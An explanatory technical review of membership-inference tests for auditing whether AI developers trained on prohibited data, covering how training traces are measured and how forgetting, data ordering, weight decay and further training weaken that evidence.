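# How forgetting, data ordering and further training weaken evidence of what an AI model was trained on

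## What is a membership signal, and why would an auditor look for one?

A membership signal, or trace, is any measurable difference in an AI model caused by training on a particular example. For example, language models tend to give slightly higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text from elsewhere. Membership inference uses such differences to judge whether a given text was in the training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members. Researchers first studied these tests as a threat to privacy, and still call them attacks. An outside auditor may also be able to use them for enforcement, to determine whether a developer trained on prohibited data, meaning data that a law, licence or agreement bars it from training on.

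Proposals for such rules already exist in biology. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sorted pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while the highest covers data on virus variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion. They cite early evidence that leaving data out affects what a model can do. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on predictions about human viruses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argued that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that others do the same, and that much of the checking consists of identifying which models, data and code a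 developer used.

The European Union has gone furthest in law, though it relies mainly on disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the explanatory text reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 108* (2024), the Office does not review the training data work by work. An incomplete summary could therefore go unchallenged until other evidence contradicted it.

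That evidence may come from documents or from people. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied entirely on documents and company admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model. If a developer admits nothing and the documents are missing, the trained model may be the main evidence left.

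### How training leaves a trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training consists of feeding the model a batch of text, comparing its probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those tokens more probable.

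The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood: the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of a text, in nats per token. For a text *d* of *n* tokens,

L(d) = (1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)]

where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. A model that gave every token a probability of 10% would score −2.30, and one that gave every token 11% would score −2.21. A rise of about 0.1 nats per token thus means that the tokens became roughly a tenth more probable. Loss is the same number with the sign reversed, so training lowers the loss.

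The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights. At a high learning rate, an example changes the weights more, but so does every batch that follows. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. By comparing a series of checkpoints, a researcher can see the trace of an example appear and shrink.

Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining covers a large general corpus. Mid-training continues on a smaller selection of data, usually while the learning rate falls. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute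 for AI. The model was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 50 billion while the learning rate fell linearly to zero.

### How a membership test works

The idea is older than language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces it to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics could reveal whether a particular genome was in a database. Shokri and colleagues later applied the idea to machine learning.

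For a language model, the tester starts by computing the log-likelihood of the suspect text. This number alone is a poor guide because some text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. A recipe full of stock phrases will almost always score higher than a dense scientific paper. The tester therefore scores the same text with a reference model that did not train on it, and subtracts that score from the first. In nats per token, the difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that Wu and Cao describe (the probability of the text under the target model divided by its probability under the reference), divided by the number of tokens.

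The tester also needs a baseline for this difference. A target model may beat the reference on text that neither trained on, perhaps because its training data included similar material. So the tester computes the difference for a set of known non-members of the same kind and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. The tester classifies a suspect text as a member if its difference is above the threshold.

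The following example uses invented numbers, in nats per token.

| Text | In the training data? | Target model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper A | Yes | −2.70 | −2.76 | +0.06 |
| Encyclopedia page A | Yes | −2.15 | −2.18 | +0.03 |
| Forum post | Yes | −1.85 | −1.86 | +0.01 |
| Scientific paper B | No | −2.64 | −2.68 | +0.04 |
| Encyclopedia page B | No | −2.20 | −2.22 | +0.02 |
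| Recipe | No | −1.70 | −1.70 | 0.00 |

The target model's raw scores rank the recipe, a non-member, first and paper A, a member, last. Three members and three non-members make nine possible pairs. The member has the larger difference in six of them, but the higher raw score in only four. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so it is 6/9, or 0.67, for the differences and 4/9, or 0.44, for the raw scores. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

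To support an accusation, a test must do more than rank documents well. To avoid flagging any of the three non-members, the tester must set the threshold at +0.04, which flags only paper A. With at least a few hundred non-members, the tester could choose a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of them and report the share of members above it, called the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Even this standard is lenient, because an auditor who screened 10,000 non-members would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

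An auditor may also want to test for a whole collection of documents, since a rule will often cover an entire database or archive. This can be much easier than testing for one document, because the test pools small differences from many documents and chance variation partly averages out. In a re-run of OLMo 2's mid-training, Banaei and colleagues detected 3.8% of individual documents at a 1% false positive rate, while 13 matched pairs of documents were usually enough to detect the collection.

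### How well strong tests work

Many published tests skip the reference model because training one takes a lot of compute, and many of these tests perform little better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this was because the tests were weak or because language models reveal little about membership. They trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters (also called weights). They used training text from C4, a public corpus of web pages.

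Each reference model was trained on a random half of a fixed pool of examples, so any given example was used to train some of the models but not others. The test, known as LiRA, compares the target model's loss on the example with the losses of these two groups and computes which group it more closely resembles. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each test after finding that 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Few auditors could afford to do anything similar for a large commercial model.

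In the main experiment, each model trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio a well-known scaling rule recommends for a given computing budget.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Every model leaked some information about membership, but no detection score reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected scores to be roughly the same across model sizes, and they have no settled explanation for why the scores rose and fell instead. When they held the training set at about 8.3 million examples, detection improved steadily with model size.

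Repetition made a larger difference. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while the same architecture trained twice on half the data, for the same total number of tokens, gave 0.744. The AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. In the main experiment, a model of that size had scored about 0.68 after one pass. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference between the two one-pass scores to different learning rates.

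Verdicts on single examples were unstable. Many members had close to an even chance of being identified correctly, and a different random order of the training batches could flip the verdict. This instability is a serious weakness in evidence against a named party.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to current models. The largest model in the study had a billion parameters, and developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter (about 4,000 for OLMo 2 1B). The study does show that tests using little compute are weak only partly because of limitations in the tests themselves. For typical one-pass training at these sizes, even a test that uses a great deal of compute separates members from non-members only modestly.

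The same experiments show that a test can detect a training text even when the model is very unlikely to recite it, meaning reproduce it word for word. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that their test ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured the probability of the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, a tester would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the passage. An auditor who only prompts a model for prohibited documents and gets nothing has therefore learned little about whether the developer trained on them.

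### Why tests that split texts by date mislead

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, well above what Hayes and colleagues found. Many of those figures came from benchmarks that used dates to decide which texts counted as members. The best known, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The labels are mostly right, since a model cannot have trained on an article that did not yet exist. But the two groups also differ in subject and wording, and a test can pick up those differences without measuring anything about the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, built by Das and colleagues, that only counted words and did not use a language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark.

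In an audit, this flaw could produce a false accusation. If the prohibited documents are old and the auditor compares them with recent ones, the old documents may score higher even if the developer never trained the model on them.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the shuffled order of training. They took a checkpoint from partway through training and counted text used before it as members and text used after it as non-members. Because the order was shuffled, both groups came from the same source, and word-based classifiers performed at chance, as they should. The membership tests also performed at chance on the Pythia models, an open family trained on a public corpus, with no AUC significantly above 0.5 at any size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were lower because the tests used no trained reference model and because the members came from the whole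 of the first 97,000 training steps, so most of them were followed by a great deal of further training.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives somewhat more encouraging results. It covers all the training stages of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and matches members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on text quality and date. The best of 18 methods averaged an AUC of 0.68. The more effective methods averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, one method's AUC changed by 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the score of a plain log-likelihood test by 0.29, but lowered by 0.31 the score of a test that also corrects for how compressible the text is. Badly chosen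 non-members can therefore hide a real violation or make it look as if one occurred when it didn't.

In the cleanest designs, researchers randomly choose which texts to include before training begins. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorisation, does this with book passages, biographies and test questions, which appear in the training data at varying frequencies. A related method is to plant canaries, artificial texts whose trace can be measured later. The owner of a restricted database could plant canaries before sharing it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) treats them as firmer evidence than a test devised afterwards, partly because membership is hard to define for ordinary text. A model may have trained on a quotation, an edited copy or a reformatted version of a document without training on the document itself.

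### What an auditor may have access to

The strength of a test depends heavily on what the auditor can reach.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Prompting for recitation and comparing answers; no direct measure of log-likelihood |
| Token probabilities | Scoring any text, and subtracting a reference model's score if the auditor has one |
| Weights | All of the above, plus inspecting the model's internal workings and training it further |
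| Checkpoints | Following a trace over time; using a copy from before the suspect stage as the reference |
| Logs | Looking up the example in the training transcript, the record of which examples the developer used at which step |

Publications often reduce this list to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts token probabilities under grey-box access, whereas Ertan and colleagues count them as black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean having a deployed system's records but not the model's weights. In the same paper, the typical black-box investigator is an external regulator who arrives after an incident and needs the developer's cooperation to get deeper access.

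Such cooperation is still uncommon. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers who grant more access usually do so under private contracts. The highest level of assurance they describe, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

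An auditor who could trust the developer's training logs would not need statistical inference, but a developer with something to hide could hand over edited logs. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record that a developer can add to but not rewrite, so that a verifier could check whether a given example was in the training run or absent from it. Without such a record, an auditor can also use a membership test to check the developer's logs.

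### Four ways the signal might weaken

An auditor usually examines the finished model, possibly long after it trained on the example. Forgetting is the decline of an example's membership signal after the model last trained on it, and retention is the share of the peak signal that remains at a later point. The signal may weaken with time since exposure, because every later batch changes the same weights. Early placement may have a separate effect, because the model is less developed and the learning rate is different near the start of training. Dilution makes the prohibited data a smaller share of the training corpus. Deliberate removal, or unlearning, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data. Ertan and colleagues found that rewording data before training can also weaken the evidence.

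In an ordinary training run, the effects of an example's position and its recency are hard to tell apart, because an early example also has more training after it. Hayes and colleagues found that examples from later batches tended to be easier to identify, but we can't tell from that pattern alone whether recency or position was responsible.

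## How fast does the trace of a training example fade?

To measure how fast a trace fades, researchers need to know when a model last trained on an example. They can insert the example at a chosen step, continue training without it, and repeat the same membership test at intervals. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) did this with image, speech and language models in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They define an example as forgotten to level α after k steps if a given attack, run k steps after training last used the example, has a success rate of at most α.

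For instance, if half of the examples an attack is tested on are members and α is 50%, an example counts as forgotten once the attack does no better than chance. Forgetting is defined relative to a particular attack, so an example can be forgotten under a weak attack and still be detectable with a stronger one. An example that the attack never detected counts as forgotten from the start, at k = 0, so Jagielski and colleagues concentrated on examples that were easy to detect just after training. Unlearning is stricter because it requires every possible attack to fail.

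They used two experimental designs, INJECT and POISON. In both, they trained two copies of a model, one with test examples and one without. Both copies then continued training on the ordinary data alone, while the researchers used the attack to try to tell which copy had received the test examples. INJECT adds the examples at a single step, like a document that appears once in a huge corpus. POISON mixes them into the training data from the beginning and removes them after a set period, like sensitive data that a developer uses in pretraining but not in fine-tuning.

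| Model and data | Exposure to the test examples | Signal at its peak | Signal later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs | INJECT: one batch, repeated 10 times, at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass over the data) | Precision near 100% | About 65% after 10 epochs, or roughly 50,000 steps |
| Conformer, a speech recogniser, on LibriSpeech recordings | POISON: 20 copies of each canary, removed at step 50,000 | Exposure score 14.0 | 5.6 after 10,000 steps, about 2 after 50,000 |
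| Language model with 110 million parameters, on C4 web text | INJECT: canaries of random tokens, 1 to 100 copies each, in one batch | Exposure score about 2 | 1 after at most 10,000 steps |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are members. Guessing gives 50% when members and non-members are equally common. Jagielski and colleagues measured precision at a 10% false positive rate, so a precision of 65% means that the attack flagged about 19% of members and 10% of non-members. This is better than guessing, but a flag is only weak evidence that any single image was a member.

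The exposure score measures how easily an attacker could guess which canary the researchers inserted. The attacker lists every canary they could have inserted and sorts the list by the model's loss, lowest first, after correcting the losses with reference models. The score is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

Each point lost therefore doubles the canary's rank. A score of 14.0 puts the canary in the top 1/16,384 of the list (2^14 = 16,384), and a score of 5.6 puts it in the top 1/49. With the lower score, an attacker working down the list would need about 330 times as many guesses (2^8.4). A score of 1 puts the canary halfway down, which is the level of random guessing.

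The language-model result is less informative about how fast a trace fades, because the trace was weak from the start. Even a canary with a score of 2 is only in the top quarter of the list. The trace then disappeared within about an eighth of the training run.

### Which examples fade slowly

Repetition made the largest difference. The attack's precision fell below 70% within 200 steps for images that Jagielski and colleagues injected once, but took about 20,000 steps to fall that far for images they injected 10 times. Hard examples, meaning images on which a fully trained model still has a high loss, also faded more slowly than easy ones. An auditor who can choose which prohibited documents to test may so do better with unusual ones than with routine text.

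The learning rate affected fading mainly when it changed during training. In the ImageNet runs, it fell tenfold at epoch 60. Images injected just before the drop were still easy to detect 14,000 steps later, because the updates on those images used ten times the learning rate of the updates that followed. Images injected immediately after the drop faded unusually fast, and the speed of fading returned to normal about two epochs later. Using a different learning rate for the whole run made little difference. Model size also made little difference, although the largest image model, ResNet-101, seemed to forget hard images more slowly.

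Newer work complicates the finding on repetition by showing that some text can leave a lasting trace after only a few exposures. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined text that Pythia models can recite, meaning that they produce the next 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. It compared sequences that appear more than five times in the training data with rarer ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from other training data tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent sequences, which therefore needed repetition to survive. The same updates had almost no average effect on the rare sequences. But the study covered just 32 sequences of each kind, all of which the final model could recite, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often rare text survives.

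### A sharp peak and a slower decline

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, plotted forgetting curves for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They took a checkpoint, trained it once on a batch of held-out text, and then resumed ordinary training. They tracked the share of tokens in that batch for which the model's top guess was correct. This share fell quickly at first, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Training on the batch several times raised the baseline by around one percentage point.

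These curves don't show whether a trace ever disappears completely, because the experiment had no control model that had never trained on the batch. Language models guess many tokens of unfamiliar text correctly, and larger models guess more of them. In the curves for the 125-million-parameter model, which Potts (2026) reproduces in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, accuracy falls from about 0.4 towards 0.3. Much of the remaining 0.3 could be ordinary skill at prediction.

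Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found a way to supply the missing control without training a second model. They used a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences. It measures how much the log-likelihood of a batch has risen since just before the model trained on it, and subtracts the rise for held-out text over the same period:

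trace = [L_after(batch) − L_before(batch)] − [L_after(held-out) − L_before(held-out)]

Here "before" is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the batch, and "after" is any later checkpoint. In an invented example, the batch's log-likelihood rises from −2.60 to −2.48 nats per token, while that of held-out text rises from −2.61 to −2.52. The model has improved by 0.12 on the batch and by 0.09 on the held-out text, so the trace is 0.03. The method assumes that the model would have improved equally on both if it had trained on neither.

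Lesci and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and sampled about 100 sequences from each 1,000-step block of training. The trace of a block peaked sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then dropped. For one block in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Potts reads the peak at around 0.06 and the later level at 0.015 to 0.02, a quarter to a third of the peak. On average, the decline levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models had stronger and longer-lasting traces, and the method detected no lasting trace in the smallest model.

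By the end of the first pass over the data, at step 95,000, many blocks no longer had a statistically significant trace. But each block had only about 100 sequences, so a small trace could easily go unnoticed. An auditor with thousands of prohibited documents could detect smaller traces. Lesci and colleagues also found that the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model was predictable from the pattern in a 410-million-parameter model. An auditor who knew how a developer had trained a large model might therefore train a small one the same way and use it to estimate how large a trace to expect.

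Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart miss the top of the peak. Potts shows a finer measurement, by his colleague Jing Huang, of a text inserted once into the training of OLMo 2 7B. The loss on that text dropped from about 2.74 to 2.48 nats per token in the first 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 and stayed there until measurements ended at step 200. In a comparison run without the text, the loss stayed close to 2.74. The delay before the peak probably comes from the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of each update into later steps.

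One text is too few to establish a typical rate, but the measurement shows that retention figures based on widely spaced checkpoints are upper bounds, because the true peak was higher than the first reading. Banaei and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 1B kept 19% of the measured peak after 12,000 to 16,000 updates is therefore an upper bound too.

### Why new data erase more than repeated data

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied test questions that leak into training data. Their main forgetting experiment used a model with 124 million parameters. They measured its training in multiples of 2.5 billion tokens, the recommended amount for this model under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Between one and two times this amount, they mixed in questions from seven benchmarks, repeating each between 4 and 144 times. They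 held out other questions for comparison.

The gap in loss between the leaked and held-out questions peaked at the end of this period. After another 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text it had shrunk considerably, but the model still answered the leaked questions more accurately than the held-out ones at every level of repetition. After 12.5 billion further tokens, five times the Chinchilla amount, the difference in accuracy had disappeared, even for questions repeated 144 times. By contrast, when Bordt and colleagues trained a model of the same size on just the Chinchilla amount, with the leaked questions spread throughout, it correctly answered 96% of the questions repeated 144 times and 42% of the held-out ones.

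This seems to contradict the baseline that Tirumala and colleagues found. Bordt and colleagues suspected that the type of further training explained the difference. Tirumala and colleagues had trained repeatedly on a corpus of about 103 million tokens, while the 124-million-parameter model had kept receiving new text. To test this, Bordt and colleagues reran their experiment, but trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the leak. This time the loss gap levelled off above zero.

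A likely explanation is that a model soon fits a small, fixed corpus so well that further passes change its weights very little. The remaining updates keep moving the weights towards the same solution, and a trace that doesn't conflict with that solution can survive. New text keeps producing new errors, and the updates that correct them can damage the trace. The results of Jagielski and colleagues fit this account. Their image and speech models made many passes over a fixed dataset, and both still showed some signal when the measurements ended. Their language model made only one pass over C4, and its trace, which was weak to begin with, disappeared.

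Large models mostly see new text during pretraining, so an auditor shouldn't assume that fading will stop while the trace is still detectable. Bordt and colleagues also tested fading in real pretraining runs, using OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two of the Allen Institute's first-generation open models. They trained a checkpoint of each on questions from four benchmarks, with four copies of each question, and then continued the original pretraining.

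| | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy gain from the leaked questions | 15 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
| Further training | About 3,500 steps, or 1% of the remaining run | 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining run |
| Share of the gain lost | 96% | 87% |

For OLMo-7B, accuracy on two of the benchmarks was no longer significantly different from its level before the leak. On the other two, HellaSwag and PiQA, a gain of about 2 points remained. OLMo-7B also needed more data to forget than the smaller model did. Their forgetting curves lined up closely when Bordt and colleagues allowed OLMo-7B 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio between the models' sizes. If this held more widely, an auditor could estimate how fast a large model forgets by testing a small one. But two models are not enough to establish a rule, and the researchers tested no model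 above 7 billion parameters.

The spacing of repeated copies may matter too. When Bordt and colleagues contaminated models throughout training, accuracy rose most on the questions whose copies were spread most evenly over the run. It rose less on questions whose copies were concentrated, even near the end. Tirumala and colleagues had found that spacing out the repeats made almost no difference, but they again used a small corpus and a measure based on the model's top guesses. If the newer result is right, prohibited documents with copies scattered across a web crawl could be easier to detect than documents that the developer used in one short stretch of training.

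All the leaked texts in these experiments were benchmark questions. Bordt and colleagues warn that traces of random strings and other unique text may fade differently, so the results don't directly apply to canaries or to a database of genetic sequences.

### What a failed test shows

Bordt and colleagues describe the leaked questions as completely forgotten, meaning that the accuracy difference disappeared. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than a vanished difference in log-likelihood. The model's answer to a multiple-choice question is the option it gives the highest likelihood, so accuracy changes only when one option overtakes another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct option starts at −2.30 nats per token and the best wrong option stays at −2.20. Training on the question raises the correct option to −2.10, and the model now answers correctly. Later training lowers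 it to −2.25, so the model is wrong again even though a quarter of the rise in log-likelihood remains.

The same problem appears in experiments. Jagielski and colleagues found in one ImageNet experiment that accuracy on the injected images had stopped falling after 20,000 steps, which would normally suggest that forgetting was complete, but their membership attack still had a precision of 70%. Lesci and colleagues found that, in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even the fresh trace of a batch mostly did not show up in token accuracy, though it did in log-likelihood.

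Tests that check whether a model can recite its training text can miss even more. The developers of Pythia reported that the sequences their models could recite were spread evenly across the training run, which seemed to rule out any effect of order. Potts thinks their strict word-for-word standard hid the effect. He shows a model's average losses at step 140,000 on text it had trained on at five points between steps 5,000 and 100,000. The loss was higher the earlier the model had seen the text. A model trained on the data in a different order showed no such pattern.

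A vanished difference in log-likelihood is stronger evidence that the trace has gone, but it isn't proof either. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this with a small image classifier. They gave the attacker the full training set and the exact order of the batches, so that the attacker could repeat the training run with and without a suspect example and compare the results with the real model. This attack identified examples from epoch 5 with 97% accuracy, even after 95 epochs of training. For an attacker without that information, the signal faded steadily, even though the final weights still depended on the example.

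## Why does further training erase the trace?

Further training can mask a trace or make it decay. Masking happens because later batches push the weights in directions that depend on which data happen to come next, and an auditor can no longer tell the small shift left by one example from this random movement. Decay means the shift gets smaller, partly because common training methods shrink all the weights slightly at every step. An auditor with better information about the training run can undo masking, but can't restore a shift that has decayed.

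### How later data mask a small shift

Jagielski and colleagues studied masking in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The "model" is just an estimate, θ, of the average of some data. Training takes one example x at a time and moves the estimate towards it:

new θ = θ − 2η(θ − x) = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx

Here η is the learning rate. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − 2η of the old estimate and adds a small fraction of the new example.

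Suppose two runs start from the same estimate. One takes its first step on an example v, and the other on the opposite example, −v. Both then take k more steps on random examples from a normal distribution. A tester who sees one of the final estimates has to judge which run produced it.

The table below applies their formulas to one-dimensional data with a standard deviation of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. The gap is the distance between the average final estimates of the two runs. The scatter is the standard deviation of each final estimate, which comes from the random choice of later examples. The last two columns give the best AUC any test could achieve for v = 1 and for a more unusual example, v = 5, which leaves a gap five times as large.

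| Later steps (k) | Gap for v = 1 | Scatter | Best AUC, v = 1 | Best AUC, v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.000000001 | 0.101 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gap starts at 0.04. After ten steps it has shrunk by less than a fifth, but the scatter is already nearly twice as large as the gap, so at first the trace is hard to detect mainly because the scatter masks it. By 100 steps the scatter has almost stopped growing, and most of the gap has gone because each new example pulls both runs towards the same average.

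Their theorem extends this to data with any number of dimensions and to every learning rate between 0 and 0.5:

D_α(run with v ‖ run with −v) ≤ (2α/k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

The left-hand side is the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q,

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln[average over Q of (P/Q)^α]

where P/Q is how many times likelier an outcome is under P than under Q. If the distributions are identical, this ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. The order α is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses. A higher α gives more weight to the outcomes with the largest ratios, which would give a tester the clearest evidence. If the divergence is close to 0, even the best possible test does little better than guessing.

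On the right-hand side, k is again the number of later steps. The example v is a column of numbers, and vᵀ is the same numbers in a row. Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, which describes how much the data vary in each direction, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The product vᵀΣ⁻¹v is the squared size of the example relative to the usual variation in the data. In one dimension, it is v² divided by the variance.

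Doubling the number of later steps halves the bound. Making the example five times as large raises the bound 25-fold, so the bound for v = 5 after 25,000 steps equals the bound for v = 1 after 1,000. This fits the experiments in which hard or repeated images faded most slowly.

The factor 1/k comes from the case of a very small learning rate, where the gap barely shrinks while the scatter grows with the square root of k, as in a random walk. The divergence depends on the square of the ratio of gap to scatter, so it falls in proportion to 1/k. At higher learning rates the gap shrinks as well, and the true divergence falls faster than the bound. In the table, for v = 1 after 100 steps, the true divergence is about a fourteenth of the bound.

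A language model is far more complicated than an estimate of an average, and nobody can check whether real training data follow a normal distribution. Jagielski and colleagues offer the theorem as an intuition for their experiments, so an auditor can't use it to calculate how much of a trace should remain in a particular model.

### What theory guarantees when training adds noise

An earlier result covers a broader class of models, but it requires the developer to add random noise to every update. Some developers do this to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that including or omitting one record changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, considered a model that trains once on each of n examples in turn. They proved that replacing the example at position t changes the distribution of final models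 by a Rényi divergence of at most

[α/(n + 1 − t)] × 2L²/σ²

where σ is the scale of the noise and L is the steepest slope that the loss can have. With 1,000 examples, the divisor n + 1 − t is 1 for the last example and 1,000 for the first. The model can therefore reveal at most a thousandth as much about the first example as the guarantee allows for the last, by this measure.

Replacing one example moves the weights by at most 2ηL. Later steps on the same data can't widen this gap, so the proof divides it equally among the m remaining steps, and the noise in each step has to hide only 1/m of it. The divergence each step adds is proportional to the square of the part it hides, so each step adds 1/m² of what a single step would add if it had to hide the whole gap. Together, the m steps add 1/m of that amount.

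Several assumptions make this work:

- The loss is convex, which means that it has a single valley and no separate local minima.
- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes gradually, and the slope never exceeds L.
- The learning rate is low enough that a step on the same data never pushes two models further apart.
- Every update includes fresh Gaussian noise, and the tester sees only the final model.

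The order of the data doesn't have to be secret, because the noise hides the gap even from a tester who knows every example and its position. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, so hiding the gap depends on the tester not knowing the later data or their order.

Neural networks also break the first assumption, since their losses aren't convex. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) examined what can then happen to the trace of an example from the first step, using an artificial loss that makes the first update bias all later ones as strongly as possible. When batches were large relative to the noise, the evidence in the final model didn't fade over 25 steps. With smaller batches it faded but levelled off above zero. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) independently built a loss that carries information about every earlier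 step into the final weights, so a tester with only the final model could learn as much as one with every checkpoint.

These constructions rule out a general proof that traces fade to nothing in non-convex models, but proofs with extra conditions are still possible. For example, *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) proves that total leakage stops growing if training keeps the weights within a fixed region, though its bound is looser than the one for convex losses.

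Real training examples are unlikely to steer later updates as strongly as these artificial ones, as Cebere and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments on image classifiers also suggest this. They added an artificial update at every step, every 5 steps or every 25 steps, and their test became weaker as the interval grew, which they attribute to noise building up between insertions. So masking probably does work in ordinary neural networks, but auditors have no theorem for how fast it works.

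### How weight decay shrinks old updates

AdamW, a widely used optimiser for language models, does two things at each step. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, which is called weight decay, and then applies the update from the current batch:

θ_t = (1 − γ_tλ)θ_{t−1} − γ_t g_t

Here θ_t stands for all the model's weights after step t, γ_t is the learning rate at that step, and λ is the weight-decay setting. The term g_t is the direction that the optimiser computes from the current batch and, through momentum, from recent ones. After two steps, the weights are

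θ₂ = (1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₁λ)θ₀ − (1 − γ₂λ)γ₁g₁ − γ₂g₂

The second step has multiplied the first update by (1 − γ₂λ). A third step would multiply it by (1 − γ₃λ) as well, and so on. By step T, the share of the update from step t that is still directly present in the weights is

w(t, T) = (1 − γ_{t+1}λ) × (1 − γ_{t+2}λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

Bordt and colleagues call this product the cumulative weight decay. The final weights are the sum of all the updates, each multiplied by its own cumulative weight decay, plus what remains of the starting weights. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) credits Wang and Aitchison with showing that this makes the weights a moving average of past updates, and that weight decay helps determine how far back the average reaches.

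Take a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. Each step then keeps 1 − 0.00003, or 99.997%, of every earlier update. Half of an update is left after about 23,100 steps. Its share falls to 1% after

T ≈ ln(100)/(0.0003 × 0.1) ≈ 153,500 steps

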